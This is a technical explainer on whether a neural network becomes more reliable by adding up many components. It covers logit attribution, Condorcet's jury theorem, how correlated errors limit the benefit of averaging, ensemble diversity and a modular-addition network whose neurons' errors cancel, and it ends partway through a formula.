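# When combining a neural network's components makes it more reliable

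## Neural networks as sums of components

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Those steps use numbers called weights, which an automatic procedure called training adjusts over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Chatbots use neural networks called large language models, which take in text and produce a score for every word or word fragment that might come next.

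A neural network has many components, and it combines their outputs largely by adding them. A component is any part whose output the network adds to or combines with others, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. When people average their guesses, the average is often more accurate than the individual guesses, because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. The question is whether a network can likewise give reliable answers because it adds together many components that are unreliable on their own.

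### From text to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design so that the additions are easy to see. The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token's position. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it.

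The layers alternate between attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads. Each head assigns a weight to every position up to and including the current one, takes a weighted mix of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP layer contains neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, puts it through a simple curved function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 of each type of layer. After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

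At every stage, the stream is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Layers only add to the stream, so a later layer can remove an earlier layer's output only by adding its negative. Each head within a layer also contributes a separate term to the sum. Software usually joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding the products.

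### Splitting a logit into contributions

A linear map has a convenient property: applying it to a sum gives the same answer as applying it to each term and adding the results. So the logit of any candidate token w splits into pieces, as an equation in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out:

logit(w) = (starting vector)·u + Σ (attention outputs)·u + Σ (MLP outputs)·u

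Here u is the column of the unembedding for w, the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products, and each Σ runs over the layers. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their answers, take the dot product of one component's output with u to find how many points that component added to w's score. They call this direct logit attribution.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) used the method in *Summing Up The Facts* on prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads raised the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads raised the scores of countries in general, such as "Italy" and "Spain". Both groups raised the score of "Italy", which had the highest total.

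Attribution also works on recent models, though a component can make a large contribution without being important. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families on long texts with one relevant sentence hidden inside. It scored each head by how much it added to the correct answer's logit from that sentence, compared with the rest of the text. Disabling the 50 top-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B cut the model's test score from 0.401 to zero, while disabling random heads changed it little. Some other heads contributed about as much to the correct answer, but from the irrelevant text, and disabling them did little harm.

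Just before the unembedding, a transformer rescales the stream, which makes each component's effect on the logits harder to isolate. The usual operation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction. In both, the divisor depends on every component at once, so removing one component can change how the others are scaled. Suppose the stream holds just two numbers, component A adds (3, 0), component B adds (0, 4), and the logit is the first number after division by the vector's length. The length is 5, so the logit is 3/5 = 0.6. Without B, the length drops to 3 and the logit rises to 1, so B was lowering the logit even though it added nothing to the first number.

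The standard remedy, explained in an appendix to *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), is to treat the standard deviation as a constant, fixed at its value on the given input. The contributions then add up exactly to the logit that the model produced, but they no longer give the effect of removing a component. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the attributed contribution of each attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with the change in the logit when they subtracted that head's output from the final stream. On average the two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect. The team then briefly retrained the model to run with a fixed number in place of the standard deviation, and the difference fell to zero. GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the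 family, lost only a little predictive accuracy when retrained in the same way.

An error of half the effect is serious for anyone who reads attributions as measures of importance. It matters less for comparing which components pushed the network toward which answer on a given input, because the final division scales all the logits alike. Leaving aside any fixed offsets, the division changes the winning answer's lead but not which answer wins.

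Not every current model keeps a single running total. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, widened the residual stream into several parallel streams. Between layers, the model mixes these streams by taking weighted averages of them, using matrices of non-negative numbers in which every row and column sums to one. The layers' outputs still add up to the final result, but only after further mixing along the way. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and so do not carry over directly to such models.

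### The ox and the jury

A famous example of a crowd being wiser than its members comes from the statistician Francis Galton, who in 1907 wrote up a contest at a livestock show in the west of England. Visitors guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) went back to Galton's papers and corrected some errors in the published figures. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds. The 787 usable guesses had a mean of 1,197 pounds, a median of 1,208 pounds and a standard deviation of about 62 pounds. The exact match between the mean and the true weight surely owes something to luck, and this was a single contest, but the crowd did far better than a typical member.

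Verdicts cannot be averaged the way weights can, so a group choosing between options can take a majority vote instead. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, analysed majority voting in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that must choose between two options, one of them correct. It assumes competence, meaning that every voter has the same probability p of being right and p is above one half. It also assumes independence, meaning that learning that one voter was wrong does not change the probability that the others are right. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

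If nine voters are each independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right whenever five or more of them are. There are 126 ways to pick which five are right, so the chance of exactly five is 126 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴, or about 17%. Adding the chances of six, seven, eight and nine gives about 90%. With 25 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Voting also amplifies a tendency to be wrong. If each of the nine voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time.

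A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens rather than two, which makes the competence condition easier to meet. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, describes an extension to many options in which each voter need only be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one, even if the voter is right less than half the time.

The average of several guesses is never further from the truth than the individual guesses are on average, as the review *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* (2017) explains. Majority votes have no such guarantee. If nine voters are all right on 82% of questions, and five of the nine are wrong on the other 18%, the voters are wrong 10% of the time on average, but the majority is wrong 18% of the time. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*,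 note that a majority can be wrong up to twice as often as its average member. They also prove that this cannot happen if narrow majorities for the right answer are, roughly, at least as common as narrow majorities against it. The sets of trained models they tested met this condition.

A network resembles Galton's crowd more than Condorcet's jury, because it adds graded scores instead of counting votes. Adding the components' logits for each answer ranks the answers the same way as averaging them, since the sum of n logits is n times their average. But the components need not contribute equally, so one head with a large output can outweigh a hundred with small ones.

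### What "reliable" can mean

So far, "reliable" has meant right more often, or more accurate. Engineers also use the word for other properties, and a network can have one without the others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. It separated accuracy from reliability, which it divided into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Across 15 models, it found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

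Two further senses of reliability matter for a sum of components. Damage tolerance means staying correct when a component fails. It differs from the robustness that Rabanser and colleagues measured, which concerns faults outside the model, such as a tool that times out or a reworded instruction. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of the answers that a calibrated system gives with 80% confidence are correct.

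Combining voters can make a verdict more tolerant of damage without making it more accurate or better calibrated. In an extreme case, the nine independent voters are replaced with nine exact copies of one voter who is right 70% of the time. The majority is then also right 70% of the time, and its verdict stays the same if any eight voters are removed. Calibration is very poor if anyone takes agreement as a sign of confidence. With nine independent voters and two options that are equally likely at the outset, a unanimous verdict would be right more than 99.9% of the time, but the copies are always unanimous and are wrong on 30% of questions. So an experiment in which a network survives the loss of some components does not show that its components correct each other's mistakes, because they may only be repeating each other.

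### Same target, independent errors

The crowd argument applies to a network only if its components estimate the same thing and their errors are independent.

The total on a shopping bill does not get more accurate as the list grows, because the items are not estimates of a shared target. If one item is misread, the total is wrong by the full amount of that error. Some components of a neural network may be more like items on a bill than guesses about an ox. Elhage and colleagues describe a very small transformer, with one attention layer and no MLP, as an ensemble. One term predicts the next token from the current token alone, and each head adjusts the prediction using some earlier token. All the terms give points to the same candidates, but each draws on different evidence. In the Colosseum example, the heads that favour countries in general cannot tell Italy from Spain. If those heads fail,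 part of the calculation is missing, not just one vote among many.

Independence is doubtful for several reasons, the first being that all the heads in a layer work from the same text. These heads take no input from one another, but that is not enough to make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against inferring that votes are statistically independent just because no voter influences another. Jurors who have heard the same lying witness, for example, will tend to make the same mistake even if they never talk to each other. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that when shared circumstances sometimes mislead a group, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their reliability typically levels off short of certainty.

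The components are also trained on the same data. The 2017 review gives the example of schoolchildren who all learned from one textbook which mushrooms are safe to eat. A few children's answers about a mushroom predict the rest, so asking more children doesn't help if the textbook is wrong. A falsehood that appears often in a model's training text could likewise push many components towards the same wrong token.

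Training reduces the loss function, which measures error only in the network's final output. No component is rewarded for being right by itself, and the change to each weight depends on the current values of all the others. It is not obvious how this affects the components' errors. Components might come to make the same mistakes, or one might come to offset another's. Offsetting errors would be better for accuracy than independent ones, but removing either component would then expose the other's errors.

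Finally, most components receive input that earlier ones have changed. A head in layer 20 takes its input from a stream that already holds the output of layers 1 to 19. The nearest equivalent in the jury literature is an opinion leader, whom each voter copies with some fixed probability. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that a very large group remains infallible only if this probability stays below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the probability that a voter is right. For voters who are right 70% of the time, the limit is about 29%. If they copy the leader more often than that, a very large group will be wrong almost every time the leader is. Later layers can do more than copy. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads erase what earlier layers have added to the stream by adding its negative.

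## How correlated errors limit the gain from averaging

Even a weak correlation between errors sharply limits how much averaging can help. In the simplest case, n components all estimate the same quantity. Each is right on average, and its errors have variance σ², which here is the average squared error. The errors of any two components have correlation ρ. At ρ = 0 the errors don't tend to rise and fall together, and at ρ = 1 they are identical.

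### The variance of an average

The variance of a sum of errors is the sum of their variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. In this case each covariance is ρσ², and there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the sum has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Taking the average divides the sum by n and its variance by n²:

variance of the average = σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

When ρ is positive, each component's error behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ² and an independent part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The independent parts cancel as n grows, but averaging leaves the shared part unchanged because it is the same in every component.

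With n = 100 components and a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the average has variance 0.109σ². Independent errors would give 0.01σ², so this weak correlation makes the variance almost eleven times as large. The effective number of components is the number of independent components that would give the same variance. It equals n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), or about 9.2 in this example. It never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 10 here, however large n is.

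| Error correlation ρ | 10 components | 100 components | 1,000 components | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Most of the possible reduction in variance comes from the first few components. Averaging n components achieves a fraction 1 − 1/n of it whatever the correlation, so three components achieve two thirds and ten achieve 90%.

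Negative correlations reduce the variance of the average, and when there are many components, very small ones can reduce it to zero. This happens when ρ equals −1/(n − 1), the lowest value that all pairs can share. For 100 components, that is about −0.01. A researcher who measured these correlations pair by pair could easily mistake the errors for independent ones, even though they cancel completely. Training might produce such offsetting errors.

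The formula also assumes that each component is right on average. If every component overestimates by 5, so does their average, no matter how many components there are.

### What disagreement is worth

The variance formula describes what happens over many inputs. There is also an exact identity for a single input, which Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, built on a quantity they called ambiguity. Ambiguity is the average squared distance between the members' predictions and their combined prediction:

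squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − ambiguity

Suppose the true value is 10 and three members predict 8, 11 and 14. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. The mean prediction is 11, and the members' squared distances from it are 9, 0 and 9, so the ambiguity, which is the average of these distances, is 6. The difference between 7 and 6 is 1, which is the squared error of the mean prediction. If the members had instead predicted 13, 14 and 15, the ambiguity would be only 0.67, and averaging would reduce the squared error only from 16.67 to 16.

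Computing the ambiguity does not require the true answer, so unlabelled inputs are enough. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the members' average squared error is always at least as large as the ambiguity. Strong disagreement therefore proves that the members have large errors on average, but members that agree closely can still be wrong.

For the equally correlated components above, the expected ambiguity is σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/n). With 100 components and ρ = 0.1, this is 0.891σ², and subtracting it from σ² gives 0.109σ² again.

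A more general version covers members that differ in quality and are not right on average. Naonori Ueda and Ryohei Nakano published it in 1996, and Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, set it beside their own result. It splits the expected squared error of an average into three terms:

(average bias)² + (1/n) × average variance + (1 − 1/n) × average covariance

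Bias here is the gap between a member's typical prediction and the truth, and the covariance is averaged over pairs of different members. The biases keep their signs, so a member that tends to overestimate can offset one that tends to underestimate. With no bias and equal correlations, the expression reduces to the variance formula.

Both identities hold only for squared error and a plain or weighted average. Language models train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Wood and colleagues found a decomposition that covers both losses and several others. Apart from noise in the answers themselves, which no model can predict, it reads:

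expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity

Bias, variance and diversity here describe the same members trained many times on different samples of data. A member's bias is the loss of its central prediction across those runs, and its variance is how far its predictions from individual runs spread around that central prediction. Diversity is how far the members' predictions spread around their combined prediction. For squared error, diversity equals the expected ambiguity.

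If all the members belong to one family, such as networks with the same architecture and training procedure, diversity can never exceed the average variance. Averaging can then remove errors that vary between training runs, but not those that the whole family tends to make. Wood and colleagues found this with decision trees, a simple kind of model, trained to predict California house prices. The average of 30 trees of unlimited depth had a squared error of about 0.30, of which about 0.28 was bias. Members from different families can have different biases, which may partly cancel.

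### Why more diversity is not always better

Diversity enters the ensemble's error with a minus sign, so increasing it reduces that error if the members' own errors don't rise. Krogh and Vedelsby concluded that members should disagree as much as possible, though they also noted this condition.

The earlier example shows why that condition matters. If the three members predict 2, 11 and 20 instead of 8, 11 and 14, the ambiguity rises from 6 to 54, but their average squared error also rises, from 7 to 55. The mean prediction is still 11, so the added disagreement only cancels the added error.

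Wood and colleagues found the same trade-off in networks that classify handwritten digits. They compared ensembles of small networks, which had one hidden layer of 20 neurons, with ensembles of larger networks, which had one hidden layer of 100. The small networks were clearly more diverse, but the larger ones gave the better ensemble because their lower bias and variance outweighed their lower diversity.

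Diversity explains performance when nothing else changes. As Wood and colleagues added members of the same kind, diversity accounted for over 99% of the variation in how far the ensemble beat its average member. When they kept the ensemble at ten trees and varied their depth, the figure fell to about 59%, because deeper trees also have different biases and variances. Diversity among a network's components is therefore little evidence of reliability unless the experiment also measures how good the components are.

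### Unequal weights

An equally weighted average can be less accurate than its best component when the components differ in quality. For example, if two components have independent errors that average zero, with variances of 1 and 9, the error of their average has variance (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, compared with 1 for the better component alone.

The best weights for independent errors are proportional to one over the variance. Here they are 0.9 and 0.1, and the combined variance is 0.81 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 0.9. The poor component now helps a little, since the better component alone has a variance of 1.

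Correlation changes the best weights. In this example, the best weight for the poorer component is zero if the two errors have a correlation of 1/3, and negative at higher correlations. With a correlation of 0.6, the best weights are 1.125 and −0.125, and the combined variance is again 0.9. Subtracting a little of the poorer component helps because it removes some of the error that the two components share.

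Krogh and Vedelsby required an ensemble's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. They showed that the best weight for a member can then be zero, either because the member is too inaccurate or because it is too similar to the rest. In a neural network, training sets the size and sign of each component's contribution without these restrictions, so the network can subtract one component's output from another's.

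Better weights cannot always beat the ceiling of 1/ρ, however. When all the components are equally good, equally correlated and equally responsive to the thing they estimate, equal weights are the best weights that sum to one. A later step can beat the ceiling only if the components differ in a way it can use.

### Noise that looks like signal

Neuroscientists have studied this problem because the brain, too, has to combine many noisy neurons that respond to the same stimulus. A single neuron can be about as sensitive to a subtle change in a stimulus as a trained observer, which is puzzling because an observer who could average many neurons should do much better. In *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) recorded pairs of neurons during repeated presentations of the same stimulus. The correlation between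 their responses averaged only 0.12, but the analysis showed that even this weak correlation could substantially limit what a pool of neurons can signal. By the formula above, a plain average of such neurons is never more reliable than an average of about eight independent ones.

That figure applies when all the neurons respond to the stimulus in the same way. Now suppose that half of 100 neurons fire more as the stimulus grows and the other half fire less, while shared noise pushes all 100 up or down together. Subtracting the second half's activity from the first half's preserves the signal and cancels the shared noise. With the same correlation between every pair, ρ = 0.1, the variance of the resulting estimate is 0.009σ² instead of 0.109σ², and it keeps falling toward zero as the population grows.

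Even a neuron that does not respond to the stimulus can help in this way, as Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) show in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*. They measure information as, in effect, one over the variance of the best estimate that a weighted sum of the neurons' activity can give. Suppose a responsive neuron carries 1 unit of information, an unresponsive neuron is equally noisy, and their noise has a correlation of 0.8. The best readout subtracts 0.8 times the unresponsive neuron's activity from the responsive neuron's, which raises the information to 1/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8 units. Averaging the two would lower it to about 0.28 units, because averaging halves the signal and leaves most of the noise.

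Subtraction cannot help when the noise looks exactly like a change in the stimulus. Say that the population would carry information I₀ without this noise, so that the best estimate has variance 1/I₀. Now let the noise shift every neuron's activity just as a small change in the stimulus would, with ε as the variance of the apparent change. No readout can distinguish such a shift from a real change, so the variance of the estimate rises to 1/I₀ + ε. Information is one over that:

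I = I₀/(1 + εI₀)

As I₀ grows, I approaches a limit of 1/ε. If ε is 0.01 and each neuron adds 1 unit to I₀, then I is 50 units for 100 neurons, about 91 for 1,000 and about 99 for 10,000.

The ceiling of 1/ρ is a special case of this formula. If all the components respond alike to the signal, an error they share moves them just as the signal does. Setting ε = ρσ² and I₀ = n/((1 − ρ)σ²) gives the variance formula from the start of this section.

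A shared input can produce noise that resembles signal. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* describes this in the cortex, where neurons receive their input from a smaller population and so inherit its noise along with its signal. Adding cortical neurons cannot average that noise away. A false sentence in a language model's prompt might have the same effect on the attention heads that draw on it.

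Signal-like noise can be hard to find because larger, harmless correlations usually mask it. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* therefore tested for it indirectly, using recordings of hundreds of neurons in the visual cortex of mice. It examined how information grew with the number of neurons and reported signs of the flattening that the formula predicts.

Moosavi and colleagues analyzed larger recordings, with between 17,631 and 21,469 neurons in each of five mice, and reached the opposite conclusion. The largest noise patterns overlapped with the signal, but not enough to cap the information. They estimated that information in one mouse would keep growing roughly as the square root of the number of neurons, so doubling the population would add about 43%. They also argue that a good fit to the saturating formula is weak evidence of saturation, because I₀ can be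 any growing function and ε is unknown.

Both sides are extrapolating beyond the neurons they recorded, so the question remains open for the brain. For artificial networks, the theory implies that the gain from combining components depends on more than their average correlation. It also depends on whether their shared error points in the same direction as the signal, and whether the weights that combine them subtract any of that error.

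### Probabilities, logits and votes

When an ensemble must choose an answer rather than estimate a number, it can average its members' probabilities, average their logits or take a majority vote, and these rules can lead to different answers. With two options, the difference between the two logits is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first option. Averaging logits means averaging these differences across members and converting the result back into a probability. In an example from Wood and colleagues, two members give an option probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97. The logit differences average 2.16, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.90, while the probabilities themselves average about 0.84.

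With three members, a confident one can change the outcome:

| Probability each member gives the right answer | Mean of probabilities | Mean of logits | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.01 | 0.54 (right) | 0.35 (wrong) | right |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.99 | 0.60 (right) | 0.78 (right) | wrong |

Voting ignores confidence. Averaging logits gives confidence the most influence, because logits are unbounded while probabilities stay between 0 and 1. This influence improves the combined prediction if the confident member is right, but makes it worse otherwise.

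Wood and colleagues show that, under cross-entropy, averaging logits is the rule for which the decomposition into bias, variance and diversity holds exactly. The combination's loss is the members' average loss minus a measure of their disagreement that does not depend on the right answer. Averaging probabilities also guarantees a loss no higher than the members' average, but the size of the gain depends on which answer is right. Neither rule is always better in practice.

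A guarantee about loss doesn't ensure that the combined answer is correct. In the first row of the table, the members' average cross-entropy is 1.68, and averaging their logits lowers it to 1.04. The combined answer is still wrong, even though two of the three members are right. The loss is lower because the combination is less confident in the wrong answer than the third member is.

Neural networks add their components' logits instead of averaging them, which makes the probabilities more extreme. If two components each give one of two possible answers a probability of 0.7, averaging their logits gives 0.7 and adding them gives about 0.84. The higher figure is well calibrated if the components draw on independent evidence and the two answers were equally likely initially. If the second component is a copy of the first, 0.7 is the right figure. Training can adjust the scale of the contributions,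 but the right scale depends on how correlated the errors are. A network whose components start making the same mistakes on unfamiliar inputs could therefore become overconfident.

Majority voting lacks even the guarantee about loss, because disagreement among voters can do harm as well as good. If six of nine voters are right, the vote reduces the error rate on that question from the members' 3/9 to zero. If six are wrong, the vote raises it from 6/9 to one. Three voters dissent in both cases, but in the second the dissenters are right and are outvoted. Wood and colleagues prove that, for every combining rule, the effect of disagreement on the share of wrong answers depends on what the right answers are, so nobody can calculate it from the members' predictions alone.

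### When a majority vote helps

Condorcet's theorem guarantees that voting helps only when the voters' errors are independent, which is rarely true of trained models. Theisen and colleagues replaced independence with their condition on narrow majorities, under which a vote cannot do worse than its average member. They found that the possible improvement over that average depends on the ratio of disagreement to error. Disagreement is how often two randomly chosen members give different answers, and error is the members' average error rate.

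Voting can reduce the error rate by at most a fraction equal to the ratio of the members' pairwise disagreement rate to their average error rate. With two possible answers, the reduction is also at least this ratio minus one. If members are wrong on 10% of inputs and pairs of them disagree on 4%, the ratio is 0.4, so voting can remove at most 40% of the errors and leaves an error rate of at least 6%. If pairs disagree on 15%, the ratio is 1.5, so voting removes at least half of the errors. With ten possible answers, the lower bound is weaker and guarantees a gain only when the ratio exceeds about 1.44.

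The ratio is often below one for modern neural networks. In tests on image classifiers, Theisen and colleagues found ratios below one only among networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly, and voting helped these networks much less than others. They also tested 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, each pretrained from a different random starting point and then trained further on seven language tasks. The ratio was below one on all seven, and the gains from voting were small. Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, kept the benefit of voting even when the trees fitted their training data perfectly. A tree stops growing once it makes no training errors, so it cannot become much larger than it needs to be to fit the data, whereas a neural network can.

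Kim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, made these predictions sharper with a quantity they call polarization. Its numerator is the share of inputs on which more than half of the members are wrong. Its denominator is the probability that two members, drawn at random with repeats allowed, are both wrong on the same input. Rearranging the definition gives a limit on the error of a vote, provided that the ensemble has a rule for breaking ties:

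error rate of the vote ≤ polarization × probability that two random members are both wrong

If 75% of an ensemble's members always answer A and 25% always answer B, on a test where each answer is right half the time, the majority is wrong on half of the inputs. Two random members are both wrong with probability (0.25² + 0.75²)/2, or 0.3125, so the polarization is 0.5/0.3125 = 1.6. If the members split 51 to 49 instead, the majority is still wrong half the time, but two random members are both wrong only about 25% of the time. The polarization rises to about 2 because fewer members are wrong when the majority is wrong.

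Polarization ranges from 0 to 4, but is at most 2 in an ensemble that meets the condition of Theisen and colleagues. Kim and colleagues measured it for several kinds of image classifier and found that it was nearly constant for a given dataset, whatever the architecture or training settings. They conjecture, but have not proved, that it stays below 4/3 for independently trained networks that fit their training data perfectly. All but one of the networks of this kind that they tested fell below that value. If the conjecture holds and two random members are both wrong on 6% of inputs, the vote is wrong on at most 8%.

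This makes it possible to judge a large ensemble from a small one. Kim and colleagues used the errors and disagreements of three networks to predict how often a vote among a larger number would be wrong. Their calculation relies on disagreement growing in proportion to 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of networks, which is the same pattern of diminishing returns as in the variance formula. The predictions were close to the actual error rates in all five combinations of network and dataset for which the paper shows results.

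## Neurons that vote in a small arithmetic network

Testing whether a network's components correct each other's errors requires separating the signal in each component's output from the error. Nobody knows how to do this for most networks, but it can be done for a small network that adds whole numbers the way a clock does. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for what each neuron in this network contributes. When the contributions are added together, most of the neurons' errors cancel, but one error that they share remains.

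### The task and the trained weights

Modular addition wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 gives 2. He et al. used addition modulo 23, which takes numbers from 0 to 22 and subtracts 23 from any total of 23 or more. For example, 15 + 12 is 27, so the right answer is 4. The main experiments trained the network on all 529 possible pairs of inputs.

The network has two layers and 512 neurons. Each neuron has one input weight for each of the 23 numbers and one output weight for each of the 23 possible answers. A neuron adds its input weights for the two inputs, x and y, and applies the ReLU function, which turns negative totals into zero. It then multiplies the result by each of its output weights. These 23 products are the neuron's vote. The network adds the votes of all 512 neurons and picks the answer with the highest total.

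The weights are random at first, but training turns them into waves. Plotted in order from 0 to 22, a neuron's input weights trace a cosine curve:

input weight for the number j = α cos(ωj + φ), where ω = 2πk/23

Here α is the height of the wave, the frequency k is the number of cycles it makes over the 23 numbers, and the phase φ is how far it is shifted sideways. There are only 11 different frequencies, because a wave with 12 cycles has the same values at whole numbers as some wave with 11, a wave with 13 matches some wave with 10, and so on. The output weights form a wave of the same frequency with exactly twice the phase, β cos(ωj + 2φ).

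He and colleagues also found that all 11 frequencies were present across the neurons, with about 46 neurons for each. Among neurons with the same frequency, the phases were spread almost evenly around the full circle. The wave heights were nearly the same in all neurons, so no single neuron dominated the sum.

Earlier work had already found the waves. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed that a small transformer trained on modular addition represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotating around a circle. They confirmed this by removing individual frequencies. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named that method the Clock. They found that similar networks often use a different method, the Pizza, and run several imperfect copies of it in parallel. The newer work explains how imperfect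 copies can together produce a correct answer.

### One neuron's vote

A single neuron in this network does no better than guessing. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so a neuron's vote is always its output wave multiplied by zero or a positive number. The inputs change the size of the vote but not how it ranks the answers. A neuron whose output wave peaks at 4 always scores 4 highest, and 4 is the right answer for only 23 of the 529 pairs, or 1 in 23. A jury of such neurons would therefore fail Condorcet's competence condition.

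The useful information is in the size of the vote. To extract it, He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring, which makes the mathematics easier. Standard identities for cosines then split a neuron's vote for answer j into three terms with a common factor:

a cos²(ω(x − y)/2) × [cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2 cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)]

The constant a is α²β. The signal is cos(ω(x + y − j)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when j is the correct sum. It does not contain the phase φ, so it is the same for every neuron of that frequency. The other two terms depend on φ and are errors. They are larger than the signal, as 2 cos(ωj + 2φ) alone can be twice as large.

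### How the phases cancel errors

Adding up neurons with different phases can remove the errors while preserving the signal. Take three neurons of the same frequency with phases of 0°, 120° and 240°. Doubling these gives 0°, 240° and 480°, which is equivalent to 120°. The doubled phases are still evenly spaced around the circle, and three cosines with evenly spaced phases always add to zero. Quadrupling the phases has the same result, so both error terms vanish, while the three signals add up.

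Over all inputs and answers, the errors of any two of the three neurons have a correlation of −0.5, the lowest value possible when all three pairs are equally correlated. Removing one neuron would bring back the errors it was cancelling.

Evenly spaced phases do not always cancel the errors. With four neurons at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, quadrupling turns every phase into a multiple of 360°, so the errors that contain 4φ add up instead of cancelling. The exact requirement is that both the doubled and the quadrupled phases balance around the circle.

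A trained network meets this requirement only approximately, by having many neurons. He and colleagues trace the variety of phases and frequencies to the random starting weights. Each neuron starts as a mixture of all 11 frequencies. While the weights are small, the neurons hardly affect one another, and the frequencies within each neuron grow at different rates. The frequency that comes to dominate tends to be one that starts out large and whose output phase is already close to twice its input phase. Because the starting mixtures differ, the neurons end up with different frequencies and phases. In this network, random variation between neurons was enough to make their errors cancel, so training did not have to coordinate them.

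### Why one frequency is not enough

Once the phase errors have cancelled, the neurons of a single frequency give the correct sum the highest score, but only by a small margin. At frequency 1, the answers on either side of the correct one score 96% as much. At frequency 5, the highest-scoring wrong answers also score 96%, but they are nine places away from the correct answer on either side. Only the correct answer gets the top score at every frequency. Adding the 11 signals gives it a score of 11, while every wrong answer gets exactly −½.

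The common factor, cos²(ω(x − y)/2), is another reason to have several frequencies. For the inputs 15 and 12, it is 0.98 at frequency 8 but 0.005 at frequency 4. The neurons of frequency 4 contribute almost nothing for this pair, so the network has to rely on the other frequencies.

The network combines its neurons in two ways. Neurons with the same frequency estimate the same thing, and their errors cancel as they do when a crowd's guesses are averaged. Neurons with different frequencies rule out different wrong answers. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result in number theory. If a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Either remainder alone leaves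 several possible numbers, and learning the same remainder twice would not rule out any more of them.

A network needs all the frequencies to give the correct answer the largest possible lead, but it can be accurate with far fewer. McCracken and colleagues calculated how many randomly chosen frequencies are enough for the correct answer to lead every wrong one by a given share of the top score. By their formula, four frequencies give at least a 90% chance of a lead above 10% for numbers modulo 23. For numbers modulo 997, where there are 498 frequencies to choose from, seven are enough. The calculation assumes that each frequency contributes only its signal, without the common factor.

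### The error that survives

That factor turns out to matter. He and colleagues added up the votes of all the neurons under ideal conditions, with N neurons for each frequency, equal values of a and perfectly balanced phases. For numbers modulo p, the total score for answer j is:

(aN/2) × [−1 + p/2 if j is x + y, + p/4 if j is 2x, + p/4 if j is 2y]

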